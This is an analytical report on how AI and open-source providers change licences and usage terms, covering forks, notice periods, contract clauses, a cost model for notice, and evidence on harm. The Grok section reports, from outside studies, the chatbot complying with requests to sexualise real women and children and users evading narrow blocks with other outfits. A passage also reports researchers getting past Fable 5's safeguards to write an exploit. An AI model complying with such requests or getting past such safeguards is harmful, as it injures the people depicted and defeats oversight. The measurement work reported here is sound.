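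Lumbard, Afzali and Link (2026), in *Before and After the Switch*, studied projects that mostly had no large outside community. They compared the year before relicensing with the year after at MongoDB, Terraform, Kibana (a companion program to Elasticsearch) and Schema Registry (a tool for handling streams of data). They found no mass departure of core outside contributors, and activity was mostly stable or slightly lower, but they suggest that relicensing may stall a community's growth. Together with Foster's figures, these findings make Redis look like the exception, because it depended on outside contributors more than most of the other projects did.

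### Coming back to an open-source licence

Elastic added the AGPL as a third licence option for Elasticsearch on August 29, 2024. Amazon transferred OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation less than three weeks later. Redis added the AGPL on May 1, 2025.

Neither company restored its old licence. Redis's old BSD licence let a firm modify the software, sell access to the result and keep its changes secret, whereas the AGPL requires the firm to publish them. Redis can also copy code from its BSD-licensed fork, Valkey, but Valkey can't use Redis's AGPL code.

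Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and had rejoined the company in December 2024, thought the SSPL "failed to be accepted by the community". He didn't mention Valkey when he explained the decision, but RedMonk finds it implausible that the fork played no part. It probably did, since Redis was losing contributors to a free replacement. The timing doesn't prove it, though, and Sanfilippo had been arguing inside the company for an approach the community would accept.

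Redis's return to open source had brought back few outside contributors by spring 2026. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that the company's own staff still dominated work on Redis, while many other contributors each did a little. People who had moved to Valkey were by then running their own project.

### Whether relicensing paid

These companies changed their licences to increase or protect their income. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) examined the accounts of MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, which makes Schema Registry. Revenue kept rising after each change, but no faster than before. MongoDB's market value grew greatly, Elastic's grew moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was profitable at the time. Three of them were RedMonk's clients, which if anything makes its unflattering result more credible.

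The result is weaker than it first appears. Confluent changed its licence before it went public, so RedMonk had no earlier accounts to compare, and HashiCorp had been on the BSL for only a year. A steady growth rate could mean that the new licence did nothing, or that it prevented a slowdown that competition from cloud companies would otherwise have caused. RedMonk acknowledges that nobody can observe what would have happened without the change. Redis, a private company, wasn't in the sample.

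One company reports gains from a different kind of restriction. Buoyant develops Linkerd, which manages traffic between parts of an application. In February 2024 it kept the source code open but reserved the tested, ready-to-install releases for customers. By October it said it had doubled its recurring revenue, become profitable and hired more people to work on the open-source project. This is Buoyant's own account, but it suggests that a company may be able to charge for something users need without changing the licence.

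### How many people use the forks

Programmers are easy to count because their work is public. Users are not, and the evidence about them is much poorer.

Valkey is clearly still being actively developed. RedMonk found in April 2026 that it had received slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months of the previous year. Visser counted an average of 80 proposed code changes a month for Valkey in 2025, compared with 42 for Redis. But RedMonk warns that commits don't show usage. The project's own figures relate more directly to usage but are less reliable. Linux Foundation's *Forking Ahead* reported more than five million downloads from Docker, a service for distributing packaged software, after one year, but one company's automated systems can download the same package thousands of times. Valkey's *2024* cites a survey in which 63% of respondents were familiar with the fork within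 six months, which shows only that they had heard of it.

Foster roughly estimated usage from how many people starred or copied each project on GitHub. By that measure, people use both the originals and the forks, but the originals have lost some users, particularly to OpenTofu and Valkey. This is weak evidence of what companies run, because starring a project takes only one click. None of these sources measures how difficult or expensive switching was, or how many users stayed because of that.

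### What four famous cases leave out

Foster chose her three cases because they had led to forks, so these cases make relicensing look riskier for the company than it usually is. By her count, companies moved about 18 projects away from open-source licences between 2018 and late 2024. She found only five forks that lasted, and all five came from the Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis decisions. Users of most of the other projects must have accepted the new terms, bought a licence, stayed on an old version or stopped using the software, but no study has counted how many did each.

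The companies also chose when to change their licences, and they did so after their products had become popular and often when investors wanted better returns. Comparing the years before and after therefore mixes the effect of the new licence with the effect of whatever prompted it.

*Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026) is broader, covering 105 open-source data and AI projects from 2018 to May 2026. Fifteen of them moved to a source-available licence. Among projects controlled by a single venture-backed company, 46% had at least one setback, such as a licence change, removed features or an abandoned free edition, compared with 2.5% of projects that a foundation governed without venture money behind them. The sample comes mostly from popularity rankings and foundation lists, so it misses projects that died before many people noticed them. The study also can't show that venture funding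 causes these setbacks.

Dmitrenko's catalogue contains one good example of how a company can limit its own ability to change a licence later. In April 2025 Synadia tried to withdraw its messaging program NATS from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and move it to the BSL. It would have lost the name, because it had given the trademark to the foundation's parent when it donated the project. Within weeks it agreed to keep the core of NATS open source. Linkerd belonged to the same foundation, but Buoyant still put the finished releases behind a paywall.

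### How far the comparison with AI goes

The SSPL and the BSL were aimed at competitors and didn't restrict anything most database users did, so those users had no reason to leave. The nearest equivalent in AI is a ban on training rival models, whereas a ban on unreviewed medical summaries takes a product away from an ordinary customer. The muted reaction to MongoDB's 2018 licence change is therefore weak evidence of how AI users would respond to a ban like the medical one.

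The software changes also applied only to new versions, and anyone who disliked them could in principle fork the last open version. This made the changes much easier to defend. When Amazon forked Elasticsearch, the fork hurt Elastic's sales. A right to keep using the old version is a problem for a safety rule, because a firm that keeps old model weights to escape the rule may harm patients.

The BSL's expiry date has a similar problem, because a safety rule would lapse on a fixed date whether or not the danger had passed. An expiry date does suit a ban on competition, since a rival gains little from four-year-old code, and an AI developer could sensibly use one for clauses that protect its business.

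Customers of a hosted model can't fork it. Amazon could launch OpenSearch because it had a complete copy of Elasticsearch 7.10.2, but a firm that uses Claude over a network has no copy of the model. It can only switch to a substitute, as MongoDB users could switch to DocumentDB. But a substitute model may recommend a different dose for the same patient file, whereas two databases that accept the same commands should return the same records.

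Open weights are closer to open-source code, and in one respect they are easier to keep using. An old database becomes dangerous to run once attackers find flaws that nobody fixes. Old weights don't have this problem, although the software that runs them does, and their medical knowledge goes out of date.

Improving open-weight models is much harder. OpenTofu's 31 main contributors had never worked on the program they took over, but they could read its code and change it line by line. Nobody can do that with billions of parameters. A much better general model usually takes a new training run, with data that the original developer may never have released and more computing power than most users could afford. If a developer of open weights tightened the terms on its next release, most users would probably wait for another company's model instead of building a successor themselves.

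Forks also need people with money at stake. Amazon and Google could pay engineers to work on Valkey because they sold Redis to their own customers. An AI usage rule typically affects only a few customers, who have little reason to pool their money and no shared product to save.

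## What AI users lose when terms change, and how much notice they need

Customers of a hosted model who can't accept new terms must change their product or move it to another model. Moving can mean redoing prompts and tests. The medical-records firm's developers have spent months adjusting their prompts until the model reliably separates a patient's current drugs from those the patient has stopped taking. Another model may respond differently to the same prompts or format its answers in a way the firm's software can't read. The firm has also tested its summaries against files that doctors had already read, and clinics approved the product because of those tests.

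Fine-tuned versions are the hardest to move. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples, and with a hosted model the result stays on the provider's servers. A customer that switched providers would keep its examples but would have to pay to train and test a new version. Even the US government could have faced this problem under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of its contract clause for AI purchases. The draft gave agencies ownership of custom versions but left the underlying models with suppliers. It also required suppliers to delete the custom versions when the contract ended, unless told otherwise.

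Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of what it costs a firm to move from one hosted model to another. The evidence is better for one part of that cost, repeating tests.

### Why old tests do not carry over

*Auditing a Moving Target* tested how models from five providers made decisions for an investment fund. Each model read a start-up's pitch, with the founder's name and university varied, and decided whether to invest and how much. The tests ran in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all. Every model favoured founders from elite universities each time. But in all four cases where a newer model had succeeded one tested in 2025, the overall pattern of bias differed significantly.

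An old test can mislead when applied to a new model. From one DeepSeek model to its successor, the gap in amounts between elite and other founders who received money fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. But the gap in the share of founders who received anything rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, so a fund that checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

Three of the four comparisons involved models tested a year apart, so changes in how the providers ran them may explain some of the differences. Investment decisions are also very different from medical summaries, but the records firm would still be unwise to rely on its old tests after moving to a new model.

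The firm should also repeat its tests if it doesn't switch. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a different pattern of bias after a year under the same name, and its preference for elite founders had shrunk by about a fifth. Some of the testing that switching requires is therefore work a careful customer would have to do anyway.

Running the tests can be quick. In the October round, Claude answered 5,400 requests in a little over an hour. People need much longer to decide which answers are acceptable and to persuade clinics to approve the product again. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises buyers to keep their own test cases and compare the two models' failures, speed and cost per completed task. Without this, Zava writes, the time before a switch is "just a countdown". The testing tools can disappear too. OpenAI scheduled its Evals testing service to shut down on November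 30, 2026, the day Anthropic was due to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. A customer using Evals to choose a replacement for that model would have had to rebuild its tests at the same time.

### Two sudden losses of access

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all the capacity for three Claude models that it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding tool. Windsurf objected in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now published by Cognition, which bought the company in July. It complained that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and had received less than a week's notice. Windsurf could buy some capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, but not enough for all its users.

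Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan thought it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and preferred to use it for lasting partnerships. Windsurf also competed with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code.

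The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic had an understandable reason to stop supplying a company that a rival might soon own, but OpenAI had not yet completed the purchase, so that reason doesn't explain the hurry. The shortage of capacity better explains the short notice, and neither reason involved dangerous use.

Windsurf's free and trial users lost the most. They could use the three models only by opening their own Anthropic account and entering its access key. Paying users kept access but faced possible shortages. Windsurf offered them Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at three-quarters of the usual rate. By July 16, after the OpenAI deal had collapsed, they had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Windsurf coped partly because it already offered several companies' models, and a firm that had built and tested everything around one model would have had much more difficulty.

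A year later, customers lost access to two models without notice. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of a model it had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both for every customer. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons and apologised for the disruption. Its other models stayed available, but lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advised customers to consider how to keep their businesses running.

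The government lifted the order on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. The model came back with a stricter filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that this filter sometimes blocked harmless coding requests, which then went to an older model. Customers had only three days to build on Fable 5 before the suspension, so the order did far less damage than it would have done a year after release.

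### Stated notice and actual notice

Providers usually give much more warning when they retire a model. The stated periods in the table come from *Auditing a Moving Target*, which examined the documents of five developers and one hosting company in October 2026. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 example comes from Zava.

| Company | Stated notice for a generally available model | Notice it actually gave |
|---|---|---|
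| OpenAI | Six months | Three months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | Six months | Three months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Google | None | About three and a half months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model | Two to three weeks | Unknown for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026, that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14. Its policy allows a shorter period for safety or legal compliance, but OpenAI cited neither reason. Mistral announced a model's retirement on February 27 and carried it out on May 31. Google, which had not promised a notice period, gave more notice than either. Five examples are too few to rank the companies, but they show that customers shouldn't plan around the stated period alone.

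Customers have little recourse if a provider breaks its promise of advance notice. Anthropic's 60-day notice period, for example, appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms, so the company can shorten it by editing a web page.

All these figures cover model retirements, not changes to acceptable-use terms. Nobody seems to have collected similar figures for rule changes, so these are the closest evidence available. They probably overstate how much notice users get of rule changes. Anthropic, for example, gave roughly half as much notice of its last two usage policies as it promises before retiring a model.

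The difference is partly justified, because a retirement forces every user of the model to move, whereas most users can ignore most new rules. But a retiring model usually has a successor that does the same job, and the provider wants customers to move to it. If the provider bans unreviewed medical summaries across all its models, the records firm can't solve its problem by upgrading.

### Time to test, and warnings about weaker safeguards

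Notice is more useful if customers can try the replacement while the old model still works. Paragraph (h) of the GSA's March draft required suppliers to make a "reasonable effort" to provide the old and new models together before replacing the old one. Agencies would have at least 30 days to evaluate a major new version and 15 days for a minor one. According to Zava, the final clause keeps these periods, but "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee.

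The final clause also makes an allowance for suppliers who resell another company's model. If the developer retires the model, the supplier must tell the agency within five business days of finding out and make its best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it can. An agency that buys Claude through a contractor therefore still depends on how much notice Anthropic gives the contractor.

The agency can also run its own automated tests on the system its staff use. This right is valuable because a model can behave differently once a supplier has added its own instructions and filters. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

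Suppliers also have seven days to tell the government about a material change to a model that stays in service if the change makes the model's output more biased, less truthful or otherwise worse, or weakens its safeguards. The seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, so the agency may hear about it only after the model has begun to behave differently. According to Zava, the supplier must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any harm it found.

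This duty is unusual because it covers the loosening of safeguards, whereas most notice rules protect customers from losing something they could do before. An agency that uses a model to answer questions from the public may have relied on the model's refusal to give legal advice, and it needs to know if the model stops refusing. The clause is less clear about tightening. A stricter filter like the one added to Fable 5 strengthens the safeguards, so a supplier would have to report it only if blocking harmless requests counted as worse performance.

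### Comparing the remedies

Notice is one of several ways to protect existing users when terms change. The table compares it with the main alternatives when a provider forbids a use it previously allowed.

| Remedy | What existing users get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time to redesign the product or move | The use continues in the meantime |
| Grandfathering | The old terms for as long as the provider runs the model | The use may continue for years, and new competitors face stricter rules |
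| Exemption by application | Permission if they can show that their use is safe | Approval takes time and favours organisations the decision-maker already knows |
| Refund or compensation | Some of their money back | They still lose the product |
| Immediate suspension | Nothing | Careful users lose access along with careless ones |

Grandfathering suits rules that protect the provider's business, such as bans on competing with it, much better than it suits safety rules. Letting existing competitors keep using the model under the old terms loses the provider some sales but puts nobody in danger.

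Exemptions allow a provider to make a broad rule without stopping every safe use, but some users can wait longer for them than others. Anthropic had released Mythos 5, a version of the model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The government approved a set of US organisations to use it again on June 26, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other American and foreign partners when the order ended. A small foreign firm with an equally good use would have waited longer.

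Compensation can also cover costs that a refund leaves out, such as retesting. The GSA obtained a limited right to such compensation. Will reported that if the GSA ends a contract because the supplier broke the terms, the supplier may have to pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. A customer has no such claim when the provider has merely used its right to change the terms.

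Immediate suspension is justified when waiting could cause grave, irreversible harm. Because suspension hurts users the most, the provider should keep it in place only while investigating or building a safeguard, and should say when it will review the decision. A provider can also combine remedies. For example, it could stop the records firm's model from suggesting doses today, give the firm two months to add clinical review for the rest of each page, and refund the firm if it leaves.

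### The objection that protection discourages preparation

Anything that protects existing users from a change gives them less reason to prepare for it. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, makes this objection to protecting people from changes in government policy. Kaplow compared compensation to insurance. Just as someone whose building is fully insured has less reason to guard against fire, an investor who expects compensation for a reform has less reason to avoid investments that the reform would ruin. Kaplow thought grandfathering and phasing in reforms had much the same effect.

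Suppose the records firm can spend $10,000 now on a screen that lets a clinician approve each page, ready to switch on if the rules change. It thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a ban on unreviewed summaries. A ban without warning would cost it $80,000, so its expected loss without the screen is $16,000, and it builds the screen. If the provider guarantees four weeks' notice, which would halve the damage, the expected loss falls to $8,000 and the firm doesn't build it.

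One reply is that notice reduces the loss, whereas compensation passes it to someone else. If four weeks' notice would save the firm $40,000, the firm is right not to spend $10,000 in advance to avoid an expected loss of $8,000. But its calculation leaves out any patients harmed during those four weeks. Kaplow's objection is therefore strongest when the old use is dangerous and users could see the rule coming. For example, a firm that sells unreviewed medical advice should expect a provider to require a clinician.

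Providers respond to incentives too. If a provider bears none of the losses caused by changing its terms, it has little reason to look for a less harmful way to achieve the same thing or to announce the change as soon as it could. Kaplow was writing about governments, which in principle count everyone's losses, but an AI company may profit from a change that ruins its customers, as in cases of hold-up. A promise of notice forces the company to take some account of its customers' losses, while leaving customers with enough of the risk to make some preparation worthwhile.

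### When another week of notice is worth it

A provider deciding how long to wait could estimate how much money each week of notice saves its users. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 firms sell unreviewed medical summaries, and each would lose $80,000 if the provider cut them off today. That loss falls evenly with longer notice and reaches zero at eight weeks, enough time for every firm to adapt. Every week of notice up to then therefore saves each firm $10,000, or $2 million in total.

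During each of those weeks, patients continue to receive unreviewed summaries. If *h* is the expected harm from a week of continued use, in millions of dollars, and *n* is the number of weeks' notice, up to eight, the total cost is:

total cost = (16 − 2*n*) + *hn*

The part in brackets is what the firms lose, and the last part is the harm to patients. Another week of notice reduces the total only if *h* is less than 2. The table gives the total for three levels of harm.

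| Expected harm per week | No notice | Four weeks | Eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $16 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| $2 million | $16 million | $16 million | $16 million |
| $5 million | $16 million | $28 million | $40 million |

In this example, each of the first eight weeks of notice saves the firms $2 million, and any further weeks save nothing. The provider should therefore give the full eight weeks if the harm from waiting is less than $2 million a week, and no notice if it is more. If the harm is exactly $2 million a week, any notice up to eight weeks is equally good. In practice, the first weeks may save more, since a firm can quickly warn its clinics and hire a temporary reviewer. If each of the first two weeks saved $4 million and the other six saved about $1.3 million each, a provider facing $2 million of harm a week should give two weeks' notice.

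The calculation is much less useful for rare catastrophes, because nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to decide how much notice to give. Suppose somebody might use a model to cause $50 billion of damage. If the chance of this is one in 10,000 each week, the expected harm is $5 million a week and the provider should act at once. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected harm is $500,000 a week and the provider should give the full eight weeks' notice. Providers have a good reason to lean toward acting early, because a catastrophe is irreversible, whereas they can compensate firms for a suspension that turns out to be unnecessary.

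The dispute over the Fable 5 suspension was about this sort of estimate. The government acted after researchers at Amazon got past the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, the suspension prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. But the government had to decide before this comparison was finished whether to leave the model running.

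Adding everyone's losses together also doesn't show who bears them. At $1.5 million of harm a week, eight weeks' notice saves the firms $16 million but causes $12 million of harm to patients. The total falls, but patients are harmed solely for the firms' benefit. The provider could instead ban the use immediately and compensate the firms for their losses, which would protect patients without ruining anyone who had followed the old terms. Average losses also don't show how badly each firm is affected, since an $80,000 loss might close one and barely affect another.

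Finally, the example assumes that the provider must treat all 200 firms alike. Suppose the expected harm is $5 million a week, but $4.5 million of it comes from 20 firms whose summaries suggest doses of dangerous drugs. Cutting off only those 20 immediately costs them $1.6 million. The other 180 cause $500,000 of harm a week, but each week of notice saves them $1.8 million, so they should get the full eight weeks. Patients suffer $4 million of harm in that time. The firms' losses and the harm to patients total $5.6 million, compared with $16 million for banning all 200 firms immediately.

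A ban on some users works only if the provider can identify them. The order on Fable 5 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so Americans lost the model too.

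## Whether changed terms change behaviour or reduce harm

A new rule in a usage policy can reduce harm only if users learn of it and obey it, or if the provider catches them breaking it and stops them. Even then, the harm continues if users do the same thing with another model.

Suppose a provider bans unreviewed medical summaries when 200 firms are selling them. Eighty firms never read the notice and carry on. Of the 120 that read it, 80 hire a clinician to review the summaries, 20 move to a model they can download, and 20 carry on anyway. The provider catches 30 of the 100 firms that are breaking the rule and closes their accounts. Twenty of those switch to another model and ten drop the product. The number of firms selling unreviewed summaries through the provider has fallen from 200 to 70, or by 65%. But the 40 firms that switched models still sell them, so the total has fallen only to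 110, or by 45%.

These numbers are invented because nobody seems to have followed a real change of terms through all these steps. The available evidence covers one or two steps at a time.

### Who learns of a rule and obeys it

The research on online contracts mentioned earlier found that hardly any consumers open the terms of the services they use. Businesses have more reason to read them. Civitai's prompt removal of Stability AI's models, described earlier, is good evidence that a well-known business will obey a new rule, but what hobbyists did with their own copies is unknown.

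People who want to cause harm may keep close track of the rules without obeying them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that make sexual images of people without their consent, quotes a 4chan user who compared British and American law in August 2025 and concluded that "celeb AI porn is still legal" in Britain.

People who download open-weight models often have no easy way to learn about a rule. Only 21.2% of the 500 model cards that Chae and colleagues examined mentioned an acceptable-use policy, and more popular models were no better documented. A card that doesn't mention a policy is also unlikely to mention changes to it.

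McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million model repositories in 2025 and found use limits on 12.1% of the licensed models, or roughly 79,000. They also studied more than 300 customised licences that people made with an online generator over 14 months. The generator put ten standard restrictions in every licence and offered 15 more. Users often chose to restrict disinformation and seldom chose clauses about warfare or injury.

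These figures show that many developers want to limit how people use their work, but not whether anyone obeyed the limits. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for checking this as "severely lacking".

### Why downloaded copies are hard to monitor

Suppose someone uses a downloaded image model to harass a colleague. To enforce its licence, the developer would have to come across the image, work out that its model had made it, find the person responsible, and show that the licence bound them. If the harasser sends the image privately, the developer will probably never see it.

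Software companies can scan other people's programs for code they own. McDuff and colleagues point out that such a scan may reveal that a program contains a licensed model but not what people do with it. Watermarks are hard to maintain once a model's weights are public. They also help only if someone looks for them, and a small developer has few staff to do so.

Modified copies of a model make it harder for changed terms to reduce harm. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a large and growing group, from individuals to big corporations, that adapts other developers' models. They can remove a model's safety training, sometimes by accident while improving the model for a legitimate purpose, and the original developer can't foresee every change they might make. A developer's best chance to prevent misuse is therefore before release, for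 example by training the model to perform badly at a forbidden task.

### Accounts closed under the old rules

Providers of hosted models can see what their customers do, and their misuse reports are the best public evidence of enforcement. Anthropic detected and stopped every operation described in its September 2026 report before its November policy took effect, so the new wording could not have stopped them. Its older rules already prohibited much of the conduct.

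Anthropic's detection appears to have worked less well against distillation. Its terms already prohibited the practice, yet by the company's own account, three Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to have millions of exchanges with Claude. A stricter clause would hardly have deterred people who had already decided to ignore the terms, but better identity checks might have stopped them sooner.

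More detailed wording could still help indirectly, by making enforcement easier. Anthropic gave its enforcement priorities as one reason for adding detail to its policy in 2025. An investigator may find it easier to close a borderline account if a specific rule covers the conduct, and engineers need a definition of misuse before they can build a filter for it. This is plausible, but testing it would require knowing which accounts Anthropic closed after a revision that it would have left open before. The number of banned accounts wouldn't show this, because it rises both when misuse grows and when detection improves.

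### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. Users can reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, many people began using it to undress women and children in photos.

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from that January, prohibited the sexualisation of children and pornographic depictions of people's likenesses. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on January 2 that the images of children appeared to violate the policy.

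Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which suggested more than 23,000 in total.

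The rule on children was clear, but it stopped very little because Grok often carried out requests that the rule prohibited. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European research group AI Forensics, users didn't need any tricks to get these images. The rule on adults was vaguer, since a bikini picture arguably isn't pornographic. The version of the policy in force since August 14, 2026, published under the company's new name, SpaceXSI, is more precise. It names "undressing or nudifying real persons" and other edits that put a real person in a sexual context.

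In January, X made two technical changes to Grok's public account. Around January 9 it limited image generation to paying users, and on January 14 it announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikini images but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits didn't cover Grok's own app or website.

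The largest later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), collected two million public conversations with Grok in February and March and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 likely cases of abuse, and a person checked each one. In 1,526 cases, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of these, the users seemed to be asking about photos of themselves, so the table gives a range, depending on whether they are counted.

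Reuters tested Grok's private chatbot by having nine reporters upload clothed photos of themselves and one another and ask for sexualised versions. The reporters often added that the person pictured had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the results.

| Source | Dates in 2025–26 | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images from the public account | 65% |
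| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | Images of people in minimal clothing from the public account | 53% |
| AI Forensics | January 13 to 14 | The same | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | Public image conversations in which Grok sexualised a real person on request | 2.94% to 3.05% |
| Reuters | January 14 to 16 | Test prompts to the private chatbot that produced sexualised images | 45 of 55 |
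| Reuters | January 27 to 28 | The same | 29 of 43 |

The 65% and 3% in the table measure different things, so they don't show that abuse fell. The first figure includes any sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only images of real people that a user had asked Grok to sexualise. They had no data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell.

AI Forensics used the same measure before and after, and the share fell by more than four-fifths. This is decent evidence that something worked, but it is hard to say what. The second sample came after the paywall and at about the time X announced its block, which may already have been running. The paywall also changed who was using the tool, as paying users went from making 22% of image generations to nearly all of them. On January 12, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation,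 and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Some users may also have lost interest.

The contrast between Grok's public account and its private chatbot is more informative. The same company policy covered both, but only the public account had the new block, and the chatbot kept producing what the account mostly refused. Reuters also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused them all. Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two Reuters tests, but the drop could be due to chance because the samples were small.

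People can also get around a narrow block by asking for something slightly different. Of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 5.2% involved swapping clothes for swimwear, while 54.1% involved some other or broader change to a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit. We would expect this pattern if the block on bikinis had worked and users had switched to other costumes, but without earlier figures that explanation is only a guess.

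X could also have done more against individual users. Nine accounts were responsible for about a fifth of the confirmed cases, so closing them would have had a noticeable effect if their owners didn't come back. The paywall might have helped keep them out. CIR, a British non-profit that investigates online abuse, points out in *Grok’d* that a banned user finds it harder to return when a new account needs billing details. CIR also found that more than half of the abusive requests it collected during one hour on January 7 used similar or repeated language, though it had searched by keyword, which probably exaggerates the repetition.

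Some of the images also stayed online. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on January 15. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers reported images to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement.

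### Where users go

Someone who can't get an image from one service may get it from another. The best measurement of this kind of displacement concerns websites rather than AI models. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on April 28, 2025. The act made it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week after the vote, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, shut down.

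Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked at three other sites. For each deepfake section, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a blend whose activity had matched the deepfake section's before the vote. If the act and the shutdown had suppressed deepfakes, activity in the deepfake section should then have dropped below the blend's.

Posting rose instead in three sections and showed no clear change in two others. On one site, the deepfake section had about 737 more posts a week than the blend it was compared with, and 111 more newly active contributors. The AI section of a second site gained about 103 posts a week, and a request board on 4chan gained about 3,294.

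The study can't separate the effect of the act from that of the shutdown, and activity on the first site started to rise before the vote, perhaps because a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act fell in March. The result is still discouraging for acceptable-use terms, because if the prospect of a federal crime didn't reduce activity on these sites, the prospect of losing an account is unlikely to.

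People blocked from using Grok on X could easily switch to Grok's own website, but nobody seems to have measured how many did. Even if they all switched and made just as many images, the block might still have reduced the harm to victims. AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, so many victims would have found the altered picture directly under their own. Someone who makes the image in private has to publish it separately, and some people won't bother.

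For other uses, switching models may increase harm. If the medical-records firm switches to a downloaded model to avoid hiring a clinician, its patients still go without a clinician's review, and a provider can no longer filter out a dangerous dose. How many firms would do this is unknown.

### Researchers and third parties

Outsiders produced most of the figures on Grok, some against the company's wishes. X refused a request from Fontana and colleagues for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, so they collected it through ten accounts created for the purpose. They accept that this probably broke X's rules. Musk had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over an earlier study of X. A court dismissed the suit, but an appeal was pending when the center published its work on Grok.

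Tighter terms can add to this pressure. The August 2026 policy bans adversarial prompting, scraping and unauthorised automated access, and lets people get around safeguards only as part of an official testing team or with the company's written consent. Its ban on undressing real people has no stated exception for testers who use their own photos, as the Reuters reporters did. Some researchers will probably decide that such a test isn't worth the legal risk. Studies that never happened are hard to count, so any estimate of this effect would be a guess.

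Loosening the limits on a model can harm people who never dealt with its provider. Private individuals made up about 23% of the people targeted in the Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, though this figure is rough because the AI model that sorted the targets often misjudged who was a public figure. xAI had made Grok more permissive without needing to change its terms. It introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website in August 2025 and brought image editing to X that December.

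There is much less evidence about the effects of written permissions. Anthropic's ban on personalised political targeting ended nine days after the US midterm elections, so the effect of this change on voters in a major US election is still untested. OpenAI deleted its military wording earlier, but outsiders can't see what military customers have done with its models since.

### What a before-and-after study would need

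A good study would need several months of data from before the change, collected at random and judged by the same definition of abuse throughout. If researchers compared Grok's output in February only with its output in the first week of January, they would mistake the end of a craze for an effect of the restrictions.

Researchers would also need to separate the effect of the new wording from the effects of other changes. Anthropic has announced its recent policies about a month before they took effect, which allows a partial test. If customers start adding human review during that month, before Anthropic blocks anything new, they are responding to the announcement. A provider could allow a fuller test by introducing the new wording, the new filter and stricter enforcement on different dates.

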